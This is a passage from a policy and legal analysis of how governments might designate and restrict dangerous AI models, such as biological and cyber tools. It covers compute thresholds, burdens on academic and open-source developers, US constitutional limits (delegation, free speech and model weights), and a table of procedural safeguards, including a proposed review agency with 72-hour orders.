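Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning) put the number of public models above 10^25 operations at about 30, and forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 above 10^26. CSIS counted fewer models above 10^25 in May 2026 than Kumar and Manning had a year earlier, so the two probably used different methods, and the forecast is better used to show the direction of change than exact numbers. A threshold that once covered a handful of leading models could still come to cover many ordinary ones.

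Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which would cover models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year, but it would be less predictable because a developer would have to know how much compute its largest competitor had used. Like a fixed threshold, it would miss most narrow models.

A narrow model's capabilities are less likely to surprise its developer than a general-purpose model's, because a team training a model to redesign viruses knows what it is for. If a law used a model's purpose and training data to decide whether it must be tested, the developer would know from the start that a test was required, but not whether the model would pass. Testing early versions during training would give some warning of a likely failure.

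A provider's duties under Article 52(4) of the AI Act start only when it learns of the designation. A developer that fails to predict a designation therefore has not broken the law in the meantime, though it may still lose its investment.

### Academic and open-source developers

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations exempts nearly all university groups, while a capability trigger might cover a doctoral student's project. The student has no compliance department, and a three-month delay could let a rival group publish first. Uncertainty might also lead cautious universities to stop publishing weights, even those of harmless models. Other scientists would then find it harder to check results, and large companies with lawyers would gain an advantage.

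These costs are real, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. If a small laboratory makes the best tool for redesigning a pathogen, exempting the laboratory because of its size would leave out the model that most needs attention. It would be better to make the duties cheap to meet. The government could pay for the test, and a national laboratory could host a restricted model, as Rivera suggests. The AI Act's four duties for systemic-risk models would be far too heavy for a group of five people.

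Restrictions might affect only a few developers, since the Global Risk Index recommended action on only 13 tools, but a notice requirement would affect more people. If 200 groups a year each spent 40 hours submitting a notification and answering questions, the total would be 8,000 hours, or the work of four to five full-time researchers. That would be tolerable for a whole country, but only if the authority cleared most models within days. If each group waited three months, the delay would be a much greater burden than the paperwork.

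No procedure would remove the main burden on an open-source developer whose model did meet the test. The developer's purpose is to let anyone use, study and change the model, and an order to vet users defeats that purpose even if the government pays for the vetting.

### Delegating the power to officials

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Critics argue that an official who can make it a crime to publish a certain model is making law without an election or a vote.

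Under the test applied in *Touby*, Congress may delegate a decision if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for making that decision. The justices noted that earlier courts had accepted standards as loose as "fair and equitable" prices and the "public interest". They left open whether criminal penalties call for a more specific standard, because the drug statute was specific enough either way. They also found no constitutional problem with letting one official both ban a drug and prosecute the people who make it.

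The test survived a challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold the system under which a federal agency sets charges to pay for telephone and internet access. The dissenters wanted stricter limits, so the law could change. For now, a statute that named dangerous tasks and required a finding for each would probably pass the test easily.

Officials who stretch an old statute face more difficulty. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The doctrine figured in the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against emergency tariffs, and Legion, the customer that sued over the June letter, also relied on it. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) concludes that if courts extend the doctrine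 to AI, only clear congressional authority will last. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

This is a good argument against using export law as a general AI statute, but a weak one against a new law that expressly covers biological and cyber models.

### Publishing weights as speech

A developer might argue that publishing a model is no different from publishing a scientific paper. Researchers share weights so that others can examine the work and build on it, and courts are deeply skeptical when officials decide in advance what people may publish.

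Courts have accepted part of this argument for ordinary software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for decrypting DVDs. The court treated the code as speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did.

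Model weights seem to have a weaker claim to being speech than source code does, since nobody can follow an argument by reading billions of numbers. But researchers do learn from studying weights, so they are not purely functional. No court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech, which is a separate question.

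*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the most useful recent case for a government that wants to designate products by name. The statute named TikTok, required its Chinese owner to sell it or leave the US market, and let the President designate other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The Supreme Court assumed that free-speech protections applied and upheld the law as it affected TikTok, accepting that Congress was worried about a foreign government collecting Americans' data and was not targeting particular opinions. But Congress had singled out TikTok after long study. An official who stopped a laboratory from publishing after a week of tests would have a weaker record to show a judge.

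A restriction would be easier to defend if it depended on an ability shown in testing and left the developer free to publish a paper about the model. A cautious design would follow the courts' rules for film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court and carry the burden of proof, and allowed only a brief ban before a judge ruled. Courts don't require all of these protections when a rule applies regardless of what speech says. But a legislature can't know in advance how courts will classify model weights, so it might sensibly include them.

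### The safeguards on offer

| Safeguard | Objection it helps to answer | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Vagueness, arbitrary findings | Borderline models still need judgement |
| Advance rulings | Unpredictability | Training can produce unexpected abilities |
| Notice and time to cure | No hearing beforehand | The developer may publish the weights first |
| Burden of proof on the government | Arbitrary findings | Evidence about rare disasters is thin |
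| Expiry dates | Lasting harm from a mistake | Officials may keep renewing an order |
| Independent panels | Political pressure, poor science | Panels take time, and experts may have ties to developers |
| Prompt court review | No hearing, arbitrary findings, limits on speech | Judges may struggle with technical evidence |

Published criteria matter because they give courts a standard to hold officials to. MetLife won largely because the Council had written down how it would decide. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, argued in The Washington Times (2016) that agencies free to ignore their own rules would be entirely unpredictable. Officials might publish less to avoid being bound, so the statute should require them to publish criteria before they designate anyone.

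An advance ruling would let a developer describe a planned model and ask whether it would need testing. The ruling should bind the authority unless the facts change. BIS's old opinions on hosted software did not stop Commerce from sending the June letter.

The Commission, for example, gave Amazon notice before designating it. According to the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the Commission sent the company its preliminary findings on 22 February 2023, five days after Amazon published its user numbers, and designated it in April. A regulator could follow a similar timetable for a biological or cyber model if the developer agreed not to publish the model in the meantime, or if an interim order required it to wait.

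US drug law gives independent experts real weight only in permanent decisions. The Attorney General cannot permanently schedule a drug if the health secretary recommends against it, but the secretary may only comment on a temporary order. The same division would suit AI models well. Officials could act alone for a few weeks, but could continue only if scientists outside their office agreed.

Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, combines several of these safeguards in a proposal for a US review agency. When a credible and acute threat appears, the agency would have 72 hours to check it and could then issue a temporary order. An independent body would have to confirm the finding, and the agency would have to give written reasons within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Remedies would be proportionate to the danger, ranging from a software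 patch for a narrow bypass to an emergency order for an acute threat. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and Congress would fund the agency so that it did not depend on industry fees.

Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would already have test results from before the release and would only be checking one new claim against them. That is reasonable for the largest general-purpose models, but less so for a small protein model that no official has tested. A legislature could allow longer for such models, perhaps three weeks, as long as the developer kept the weights private.

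Court review is the safeguard most likely to come too late. ByteDance got a ruling about ten months after its designation, and only because the court used an expedited procedure. MetLife waited 15 months and Zalando 28. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. A statute could require a judge to rule on an interim order within, for example, 14 days, and let the order lapse if the government wasn't ready to defend it.

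None of these safeguards would compensate a start-up for a mistaken order. The government could pay for the lost revenue if a court later found the evidence inadequate, which would give officials a strong reason to check the evidence before issuing an order. The prospect of paying might also make them hesitate in a real emergency, so the money should probably come from a central fund rather than the authority's own budget.
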